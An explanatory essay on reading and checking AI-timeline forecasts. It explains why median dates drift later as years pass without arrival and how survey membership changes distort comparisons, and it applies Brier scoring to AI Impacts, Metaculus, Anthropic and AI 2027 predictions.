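Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability of a milestone evenly over the twenty years from the start of 2026 to the start of 2046. The median date is the start of 2036. By the start of 2031, the milestone hasn't arrived and the forecaster has learned nothing else relevant. The probability is now spread evenly over the remaining fifteen years, so the median is the middle of 2038. That is two and a half years later than before, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their view.

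The new median can be read off the old forecast. If the old forecast gave a probability *q* to arrival by now, the remaining probability is 1 − *q*, and half of that runs out when the old curve reaches

*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2.

In the example *q* is 25%, so the new median is the old 62.5% date.

The size of the shift depends on the shape of the forecast. The next table compares four forecasts that all have a median of 2036 at the start of 2026.

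| Forecast made in 2026 | Chance of arrival by 2031 | Median in 2031, if nothing has arrived | Remaining time in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 2034 to 2038 | 0% | 2036 | 5 years |
| Evenly from 2026 to 2046 | 25% | mid-2038 | 7½ years |
| The same chance every year, about 6.7% | 29% | 2041 | 10 years |
| A yearly chance that falls, with a 10/(10 + *n*) chance of waiting more than *n* years | 33% | 2046 | 15 years |

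If a forecaster gives the milestone the same chance of arriving each year, the median date moves back one year for every year that passes without it, so a milestone that seemed ten years away still seems ten years away. If the yearly chance falls over time, the median moves back faster. This can happen when a forecaster is undecided between a theory on which AI is close and one on which it is far off, because each year without the milestone is evidence against the first theory.

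This can happen with real forecasts too. The November 2025 Metaculus forecast for transformative AI gave a 25% chance of arrival by February 2030, 50% by February 2039 and 75% by May 2058. If nothing has arrived by February 2030 and opinions stay the same, the median will move to the date that originally marked 62.5%. That date is between 2043 and 2048, provided the cumulative probability curve keeps flattening after its median. The median would then have moved back by between four and a half and nearly ten years in a little over four years.

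Quiet years alone may move a median date later, but they can never move it earlier, because *q* can't be negative. A move to an earlier date must therefore have another cause, such as new evidence, a changed method or different forecasters.

Analysts who compare two forecast dates assume that the years between forecasts, if they passed without advanced AI, should not have changed the date. Analysts who compare two remaining times assume that those years should have pushed the date back by their full length, which is right only if the chance of arrival is the same every year. Most forecasts fit neither assumption exactly, which is another reason to store both the date and the remaining time.

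### What should stay the same on average

The probability of arrival by a fixed date is easier to follow over time than the median. In the even forecast, the chance of arrival by 2036 is 50%. By 2031, there are two possibilities. With probability one quarter, the milestone has arrived and the chance is 100%. With probability three quarters, it hasn't, and the chance is one third, because five of the remaining fifteen years come before 2036. The average is

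¼ × 100% + ¾ × ⅓ = 50%,

the same as today.

This holds for any consistent forecaster, whatever the shape of the forecast. Someone who says 50% today but expects to say 60% next year already has reason to say 60%, and should say it now. A consistent forecaster therefore can't expect their probability to rise or fall on average. They can still think one direction is more likely, provided a move in the other direction would be larger. In the example, the probability has a three-in-four chance of falling by 17 points and a one-in-four chance of rising by 50 points.

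The average includes futures in which the milestone arrives early, but people keep forecasting only in those where it hasn't arrived. A series of forecasts for an unreached milestone will therefore tend to show the probability falling, here from 50% to 33%. To judge whether the view has changed, an analyst should first bring the old forecast up to date. If *F* is the old arrival distribution and *u* is the present, the updated chance of arrival by *t* is

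(*F*(*t*) − *F*(*u*)) / (1 − *F*(*u*)).

For 2036 this gives (50 − 25)/75, or one third. If the forecaster says 40% in 2031, they have shifted toward expecting earlier arrival, even though 40% is less than the 50% they gave in 2026.

### Testing the revisions

Economists have long checked whether forecasters revise consistently. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, compared successive revisions to forecasts of a fixed event, such as economic growth in a particular year. If a forecaster uses all the available information each time, one revision doesn't help predict the next. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the forecaster is reacting too slowly to news. If revisions tend to reverse one another, the forecaster is overreacting. Nordhaus mostly found slow reactions.

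The test suits AI forecasts if the analyst uses the probability of arrival by a fixed date, such as 2040, and updates each earlier forecast for the time that has passed. It doesn't work for a series of median dates because, if the chance of arrival is the same every year, the median moves later by the same amount each year even without any news. That steady movement would look like a badly delayed reaction to news.

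Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proposed a different comparison, between how much a forecaster's probabilities move and how much the forecaster's uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent forecaster, the two should on average be equal, because large changes of mind ought to bring the forecaster closer to knowing the answer.

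The even forecast gives these numbers for the chance of arrival by 2036.

| By 2031 | Probability of this outcome | Chance of arrival by 2036 | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone has arrived | ¼ | 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| It has not arrived | ¾ | 33% | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Average | | 50% | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The averages match, as they should. The two measures also match in each row, but only because they are always equal when a forecast starts at exactly 50% and changes once. Comparing them is therefore uninformative for a single revision from 50%, but it becomes useful over several revisions. The next table shows three ways a forecast can move from 50% to 70%.

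| Successive forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 50%, 70%, 50%, 70% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

A forecaster who often creeps upward in small steps is probably reacting too slowly. One who often swings back and forth is probably overreacting.

The word "often" matters because both tests concern averages. A person might go from 50% to 70% because four small pieces of good news arrived in a row by chance. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, four in a row will go the same way one time in eight. Augenblick and Rabin applied their comparison to large collections of forecasts by individuals, algorithms and markets, where such luck tends to cancel out.

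A public AI forecaster may have fewer than ten usable revisions, many of them dates rather than probabilities. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved earlier for years, then later in 2025, then earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites their November update, whose title ends "Will Happen in 2027 After All". A forecaster may return to an old date because disappointing evidence came before encouraging evidence, so the return doesn't necessarily mean the revisions were unwarranted. Adding forecasters helps less than it might seem to, because if ten people revise after seeing the same chart of AI progress, their revisions are closer to one test than to ten.

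People also tend to publish when their views have changed, so a series of announcements, unlike a regular survey, leaves out many of the months in which their views stayed the same.

### The AI Impacts series, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. The table combines the number of respondents AI Impacts lists for each survey with the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). For the 2022 wave, it uses the restated date of 2060 but the remaining time as published.

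| Wave | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Remaining time for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The HLMI series can support very different headlines. When the 2022 results came out, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the remaining time had fallen from 45 years to 37. Grace and colleagues later wrote that the expected date had moved only one year earlier over the same period. Both descriptions are correct, but most of the eight-year drop reflects the time that passed between the surveys.

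Portfolio reports that the time horizon shrank from 45 years to 18 over the eight years of the series. Of that 27-year reduction, 19 years come from the forecast date moving earlier and 8 from the passage of time. The 19 years may understate how much researchers' views changed, because the forecast date would probably have moved later than 2061 by 2024 if their views had stayed the same.

The drift between the last two waves can be roughly estimated from the 2023 forecast, which gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. Suppose about 3 points of that fell in the fourteen months before the next survey. Once those months passed without HLMI, the median of an unchanged forecast would have moved to the date by which it originally gave a 51.5% chance. In Adamczewski's figures, the 2023 curve rises by almost two points a year before its median and by about half a point a year after it, so the extra 1.5 points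 would move the median one to three years later, to between 2048 and 2050. The researchers gave 2042, so the shift was six to eight years rather than five.

Treating the survey as one forecaster exaggerates the drift. A single forecaster who is undecided between early and late arrival loses confidence in early arrival as months pass without it, but a survey keeps giving its most optimistic respondents the same weight as everyone else.

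#### The jump after 2022

Most of the change in the HLMI date came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that interval, so researchers had major news to react to. The shift is also too large to be an effect of question wording. In 2023, even the wording that produces later dates gave a forecast of 34 years, less than the 37 years from the two wordings combined in 2022.

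The FAOL date also moved earlier, by 48 years. Grace and colleagues found this change statistically significant among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities wording (*p* = 0.0052). Of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 had earlier expected dates in the later survey and 11 had later ones. The average shift was one year earlier.

The forecast dates shifted by one year for the tasks, 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL. These shifts differ so much partly because distant dates are more sensitive to small changes in probability. In near-term forecasts, probability rises steeply over time, so a few extra percentage points move the median by months. Where probability rises by only half a point a year, five extra points bring the median forward by ten years. The 48-year shift therefore doesn't mean that researchers changed their minds about FAOL almost four times as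 much as about HLMI.

The same sensitivity can make dates move later. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date barely moved. The FAOL curve is extremely flat beyond its median. In Adamczewski's figures for 2023, a difference of 1.5 percentage points around the median corresponds to anything from 3 to 37 years. If the 2016 curve had a similar shape and gave FAOL a 3% chance of arriving by 2022, the passing of six years without FAOL could have produced the whole delay, even if researchers had not become more doubtful about automating whole occupations.

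Medians also don't show changes in the shape of a forecast. Compared with 2016, the 2023 forecast for FAOL had an earlier 50% date but a later 10% date. Researchers had come to think FAOL was more likely in the long run but slightly less likely in the next few years, so neither "earlier" nor "later" describes the change accurately.

The three changes in the HLMI date were all in the same direction, which is weak evidence that researchers react too slowly. Three changes would all be in the same direction by chance one time in four, and the one-year change between 2016 and 2022 is no bigger than the restatement of the 2022 figure, which leaves only two substantial changes. The five-year change in 2024 could be a delayed reaction to the AI systems of 2023, as Nordhaus's findings might suggest, or a prompt reaction to those of 2024.

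### Metaculus in 2025 and 2026

Saved copies of Metaculus's two AGI questions give the following medians.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | Remaining time | First general AI system | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | July 2032 | 83 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 | 75 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 11 months | November 2030 | 49 months |

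Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. Over those 11 months, an unchanged forecast with a constant yearly chance of arrival would have moved 11 months later, to March 2028. With the falling yearly chance from the earlier table, it would have moved 22 months, to February 2029. The actual date lies between the two, so forecasters may not have lost any confidence, although someone who saw only the original and revised dates would probably think they had.

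A saved copy of the full August 2025 distribution would help settle this. If, for example, it gave a 30% chance of arrival by July 2026, the analyst would find the date when it reached 65%, which is halfway through the remaining 70%. If that date was August 2028, the passage of time without arrival would be enough to explain the revised date.

The date for the first general AI system moved by three months in the same period, less than the eleven months that a constant yearly chance of arrival would produce. Forecasters may have become a little more optimistic, or they may have thought arrival before July 2026 so unlikely that reaching that date without it hardly changed their forecasts.

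Between July and October, the dates moved 11 months earlier for weakly general AI and 23 months earlier for the first general AI system. These changes are easier to interpret because the passing of time can't make a forecast date earlier. Either forecasters changed their minds or the group of forecasters changed.

Over the full fourteen months, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved five months later, from April to September 2027. The October forecast is still probably the more optimistic of the two, because the date moved less than it would have if time had passed without such AI arriving and the outlook had stayed the same. In that case, it would have moved fourteen months later if the yearly chance of arrival were constant, or seven months later if the probability were spread evenly over a range of dates.

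### Changed minds and changed membership

A group's median date can move when nobody in the group changes their mind. It can even move in the opposite direction from every member's own date, as in this invented example.

| Forecaster | Median date in the first survey | Median date in the second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 2028 | 2029 |
| Jonas | 2030 | 2031 |
| Kira | 2040 | 2041 |
| Leo | did not answer | 2027 |
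| Mina | did not answer | 2028 |
| Group median | 2030 | 2029 |

Everyone who answered twice moved their forecast a year later, but the group's forecast moved a year earlier because two people with earlier dates joined. If a newspaper reported that "forecasters now expect AI sooner", that would be true of the group, but no individual forecaster is known to have moved to an earlier date.

#### New respondents in every wave

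AI Impacts invites recent authors to each survey rather than following the same people over time. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of those who had published at two conferences in 2021, and in 2023 it widened the survey to six venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, some respondents presumably remember an earlier survey, but the published series doesn't separate them from newcomers.

In the 2023 survey, respondents from the original two conferences gave forecasts close to those of the full sample, which suggests that adding venues didn't cause the 13-year fall. Other changes in the sample could still have contributed, because authors who published at those two conferences in 2022 may differ from those who published there a year earlier, especially in a fast-growing field.

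A change in the share of respondents who studied in Asia could also have contributed to the falls in the HLMI date, but it probably doesn't fully explain either one. Their date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's, and AI Impacts found that they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. If the overall date moves in proportion to their share, even a rise from 0% to 100% would bring it forward by only 11 years, less than the 13-year fall. To explain the five-year fall in 2024, their share would have to rise by about 45 percentage points, which is also hard to believe.

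Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median chance respondents gave of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. If the 2023 respondents had simply been more excited about AI than earlier ones, these answers should have shifted too. Researchers seem to have changed their view of when HLMI will come much more than their view of what will follow. This is modest evidence, since respondents favor round numbers and a median can stay at 20% while many individual answers change.

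A constant bias does little to distort the differences between survey waves. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. If every wave attracts them equally, each date may be too early by a similar amount, and the differences remain informative. A growing bias distorts those differences. As the leading AI companies publish less at the survey's venues, their researchers may become scarcer with each new wave. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, their growing scarcity has made the later dates too late, and the true fall since 2016 is larger than 19 years.

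#### The changing crowd on Metaculus

Many people probably join a Metaculus question just after big news about AI, so the news changes both the forecasts and the mix of forecasters. Someone who registers because a new AI system amazed them may give an early date, which would move the median even if no existing forecaster changed theirs.

Inactive members cause a different problem. Someone who made a forecast for weakly general AI in 2024 and never updated it may still have much of their probability on 2025, which has already passed. Metaculus reduces the effect by giving recent forecasts more weight, but the median can then move when a few people log in and confirm their old views. To measure how far people changed their minds, an analyst would need the individual forecasts and would compare only people who were active on both dates.

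#### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids most of these problems because the institute surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. If a panelist's date for a milestone changes, the change can't be due to different people answering. The institute also collects written reasons, which may show whether the panelist revised the date in response to news or only because time had passed.

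People drop out of panels, and those who expect the least from AI may be the most likely to lose interest and leave. If they do, the group's median will move earlier, so the analyst should still compare only people who answered both times. Panelists who think about AI every month may also become less representative of other experts. The monthly surveys cover many subjects, so a panelist may go a long time before being asked again about the same milestone.

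Even answers from the same survey wave can be based on different information. The Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on AI timelines on 20 April 2026, when the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert about 1.5 hours. On 8 May, toward the end of the survey, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements. Only panelists who answered after that could have taken the result into account. Storing just "spring 2026" for the whole wave would lose this difference, so each answer should keep its own date.

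## How can a dated forecast be checked?

A forecaster can revise consistently for years and still be wrong about the date. Checking the date means comparing the forecast with what happened, which requires a deadline, criteria for the milestone, a judge who decides whether AI has met them, and a probability. A forecast with no deadline can never be shown to be wrong. If it has no criteria or no judge, people who disagree about the outcome can each claim to have been right. If it has no probability, nobody can tell how much a miss should count against the forecaster.

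### What one outcome is worth

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by some deadline scores 0.7² = 0.49 if it arrives in time and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

Suppose 30% was the right probability, and two rivals said 10% and 50%.

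| Forecast | Score if the milestone arrives | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose three forecasters give a milestone a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of arriving by a given date, and the one who said 30% has the best average score. That forecaster still can't get the best score on this milestone, because the one who said 50% will do better if it arrives and the one who said 10% will do better if it doesn't.

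Ten milestones are still too few to show reliably who forecasts better. Against a rival who always says 50%, the better forecaster comes out ahead 65% of the time, ties 20% and loses 15%. That forecaster needs more than 80 milestones to have about a 98% chance of coming out ahead. The milestones also have to be independent, but AI milestones rarely are, because one advance can bring several at once.

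Many published track records don't include probabilities, which makes their scores hard to interpret. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were right, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. We should expect a score of 48% from someone who gave every forecast about an even chance, but it would be a poor result for someone who was 90% sure of each.

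### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI, which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tried to make this testable in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

| | Anthropic's statement | Greenblatt's reading |
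|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "Late 2026 or early 2027" | The start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027" |
| Criteria | A description of the system's abilities | AI can do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all remote scientific work at a typical laboratory in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs |
| Judge | No one named | Employees of AI companies could judge the first criterion fairly easily; the other two would take longer |
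| Probability | "We expect" | About 50% |

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three kinds of work by the deadline. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require much faster progress than trends at the time indicated.

Greenblatt inferred the criteria from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other readers have understood the forecast differently. A commenter on jessicata's collection of 2025 predictions took it to cover only tasks that a Nobel Prize winner could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas the discoveries that win the prize take years. An AI system could do all such tasks without meeting any of Greenblatt's three criteria.

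The probability is also a guess. "We expect" comes from Anthropic's web post about its recommendations to the White House. In the recommendations, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is weaker and allows another half a year or more. The web post credits the forecast to Amodei's essay, but he wrote there only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took this to mean that he had no clear timeline. Anthropic also wrote in the recommendations that powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt reads that as a chance of perhaps 80% by then, but notes that it is compatible with only 25% by early 2027.

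If powerful AI does not arrive by the deadline, Anthropic's Brier score is 0.25 if its forecast is read as 50% and 0.06 if it is read as 25%, while Greenblatt's is below 0.01. If it does arrive by then, Anthropic's score is 0.25 or 0.56, respectively, and Greenblatt's is 0.88.

A reader who initially trusted the 50% and 6% forecasts equally can also calculate how much to trust each one after the outcome is known. Greenblatt gave a miss a 94% chance and Anthropic, on this reading, gave it 50%. The reader would then put 94/(94 + 50), or about 65%, of their trust in Greenblatt's forecast after a miss, and 50/(50 + 6), or about 89%, in Anthropic's after a hit. A miss would be mild evidence because both forecasts gave it at least a 50% chance. Greenblatt also warns against concluding too much from a single miss, though he wants people who made the forecast to admit it if they are wrong.

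#### What Anthropic has said since

According to Greenblatt, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had noticed that the claim otherwise disappeared from Anthropic's posts for a while.

In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei on why Anthropic couldn't buy $1 trillion a year of computing power for 2027. If the company's growth forecast was off by just a year, he said, "then you go bankrupt". The remark shows that he wouldn't risk the company on the fastest growth he could imagine. It doesn't give his probability for powerful AI, because he was talking about revenue, which could lag behind what AI can do.

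His next statement was closer to a forecast. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate AI's abilities to computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". From the essay's date, that means mid-2027 to mid-2028, and only the very start of that period falls within Greenblatt's deadline. Amodei may have moved his date later or spoken loosely. A collector should add the June statement as a new conditional forecast and mark it as a possible revision of the old one.

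Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* reports a video for investors from 10 November 2026, in which Amodei expected cancer and Alzheimer's to be gone in less than a decade. His earlier essay had put major medical advances five to ten years after powerful AI. If he still expects a gap of at least five years, his forecast implies that powerful AI will arrive by about November 2031. We can't tell from this whether he still expects it in early 2027.

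Later that month, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, so if the report is right, Claude has arguably met that part of the description. But Greenblatt's criteria are about replacing people across whole fields of work, and one proof written with a human mathematician doesn't show that AI can do that. Greenblatt's deadline was still seven months away at the end of November.

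### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and people immediately disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, attributes the claim to OpenAI's president, but his own words were less definite. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he predicts that people looking back in a couple of years will date AGI to about this time, and adds that "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

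Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he also said that it had already been achieved in March. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus's own definition has ten points, and he thinks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra meets one or two of them.

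Test results haven't settled whether Astra is AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which remove that memory. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, said that even the higher score doesn't prove AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard cites Astra's scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one for automating workflows, but neither score shows how much of the economy's work Astra could do better than people.

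A forecaster who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.49 if Huang is the judge and 0.09 if Marcus is. The collector should therefore name the judge when entering the forecast, so that nobody can later pick a judge to get the score they want. The record should also include the verdict, its date and the definition behind it.

It is easier to verify that someone has claimed to have created AGI than to verify AGI itself. In 2025, the journalist Kevin Roose predicted that one or more AI companies would make this claim, probably in 2026 or 2027. But his forecast also needs a rule for what counts as a claim. If a company's president says its system "might be" AGI, but the company's own documents don't make the claim, the statement is hard to classify.

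### Earlier forecasts by the same people

People who forecast when advanced AI will arrive often also forecast nearer events, which readers can check much sooner. jessicata grades such forecasts every year and found that most of the forecasts about 2025 overestimated what AI would do. jessicata points out that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI, so the graded forecasts don't represent opinion in general.

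In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata judged the prediction false "in the relevant sense", and commenters argued about whether he had meant lines of code or economically useful code. Greenblatt also thought the prediction had failed, but he considers the share of code a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20–40% when it was probably writing most of the code they kept.

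#### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In an AI Digest survey, 421 people made forecasts about 2025, which Epoch AI later compared with what happened. Many also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Measure | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
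| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but the revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. Part of the miss came from an outdated starting value, in which OpenAI's share dated from August 2024. Epoch estimates that with the correct starting value of $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

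Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but Epoch cautions that someone may expect AI to do very well on benchmarks and still give a late date for HLMI because they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Epoch considers this view of benchmarks a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects advanced AI to take decades.

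The results didn't show which group's dates deserve more trust. On the five benchmarks, people who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 and the rest averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

#### The pace of *AI 2027*

A scenario is harder to score because it has no probability attached. Lifland told AXRP that his team had wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that vaguer stories are more likely to come true. Some details were therefore almost bound to be wrong. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo instead estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as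 fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's didn't reach that level until October. The increase took six months instead of two, so the actual pace was about one third of the scenario's.

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred to combine the results within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate. This gave 58% to 66%, or roughly 65% overall. It reasoned that most of the uncertainty about dates comes from how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, rather than from the amount.

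Errors in the original forecasts complicated the grading. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained a mistake. The AI Futures Project had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. It explained to a reader that METR hadn't yet published its trial in which AI coding tools slowed programmers down. Because of that overestimate, the project's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original one for early 2025, which makes it look as if there was no progress that year.

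At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the forecast pace. Some of the increase may come from the project dropping several old predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had failed to reach, rather than from faster progress. At 75% of the forecast pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

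### From near-term results to the arrival date

The main objection to these checks is that a forecaster can be right about the next two years and wrong about the arrival date. Matthew Barnett, whose prediction is in jessicata's collection, expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029. Yet he doesn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then, or the share of Americans in the labor force to fall by more than half. If he and *AI 2027* predict the same things until 2029, no result before then can show which is right.

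Even a model that gets important parts right can give a bad date. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model. Alexander writes that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction spoiled her estimate. Another commenter doubts that scores on coding tasks are a good measure of software engineering ability, since the work involves much more than separate tasks.

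One way to check a forecast before its date is to look at earlier results on which forecasters disagree. Greenblatt compressed the *AI 2027* schedule so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027, to see what Anthropic's forecast would require along the way. On this schedule, AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and about five times as productive by September. Greenblatt himself expected them to be only 1.75 times as productive by the end of that year.

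He also wrote down in advance how he would revise his forecast. If AI was on the faster schedule in June, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. That would nearly triple the odds, but he would still think it much more likely that powerful AI would not arrive by then.

By then, people disagreed about how large the speed-up was. The AI Futures Project's August update cites an Anthropic staff survey from April with an average estimate of 4, well above Greenblatt's marker for June. The project suspects that employees overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo estimated 2. Greenblatt estimated 1.7, but for AI research work as a whole, where the speed-up is probably smaller than in coding alone.

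In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't settle the question either, because more computing power also speeds up development. Greenblatt had estimated that even if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%.

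Other graders have also begun to state in advance what would change their verdicts. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. The AI Futures Project treats its own pace estimate as one method among several, and expected that it would be hard, even at the end of 2026, to be highly confident about whether the scenario's takeoff would begin in 2027.
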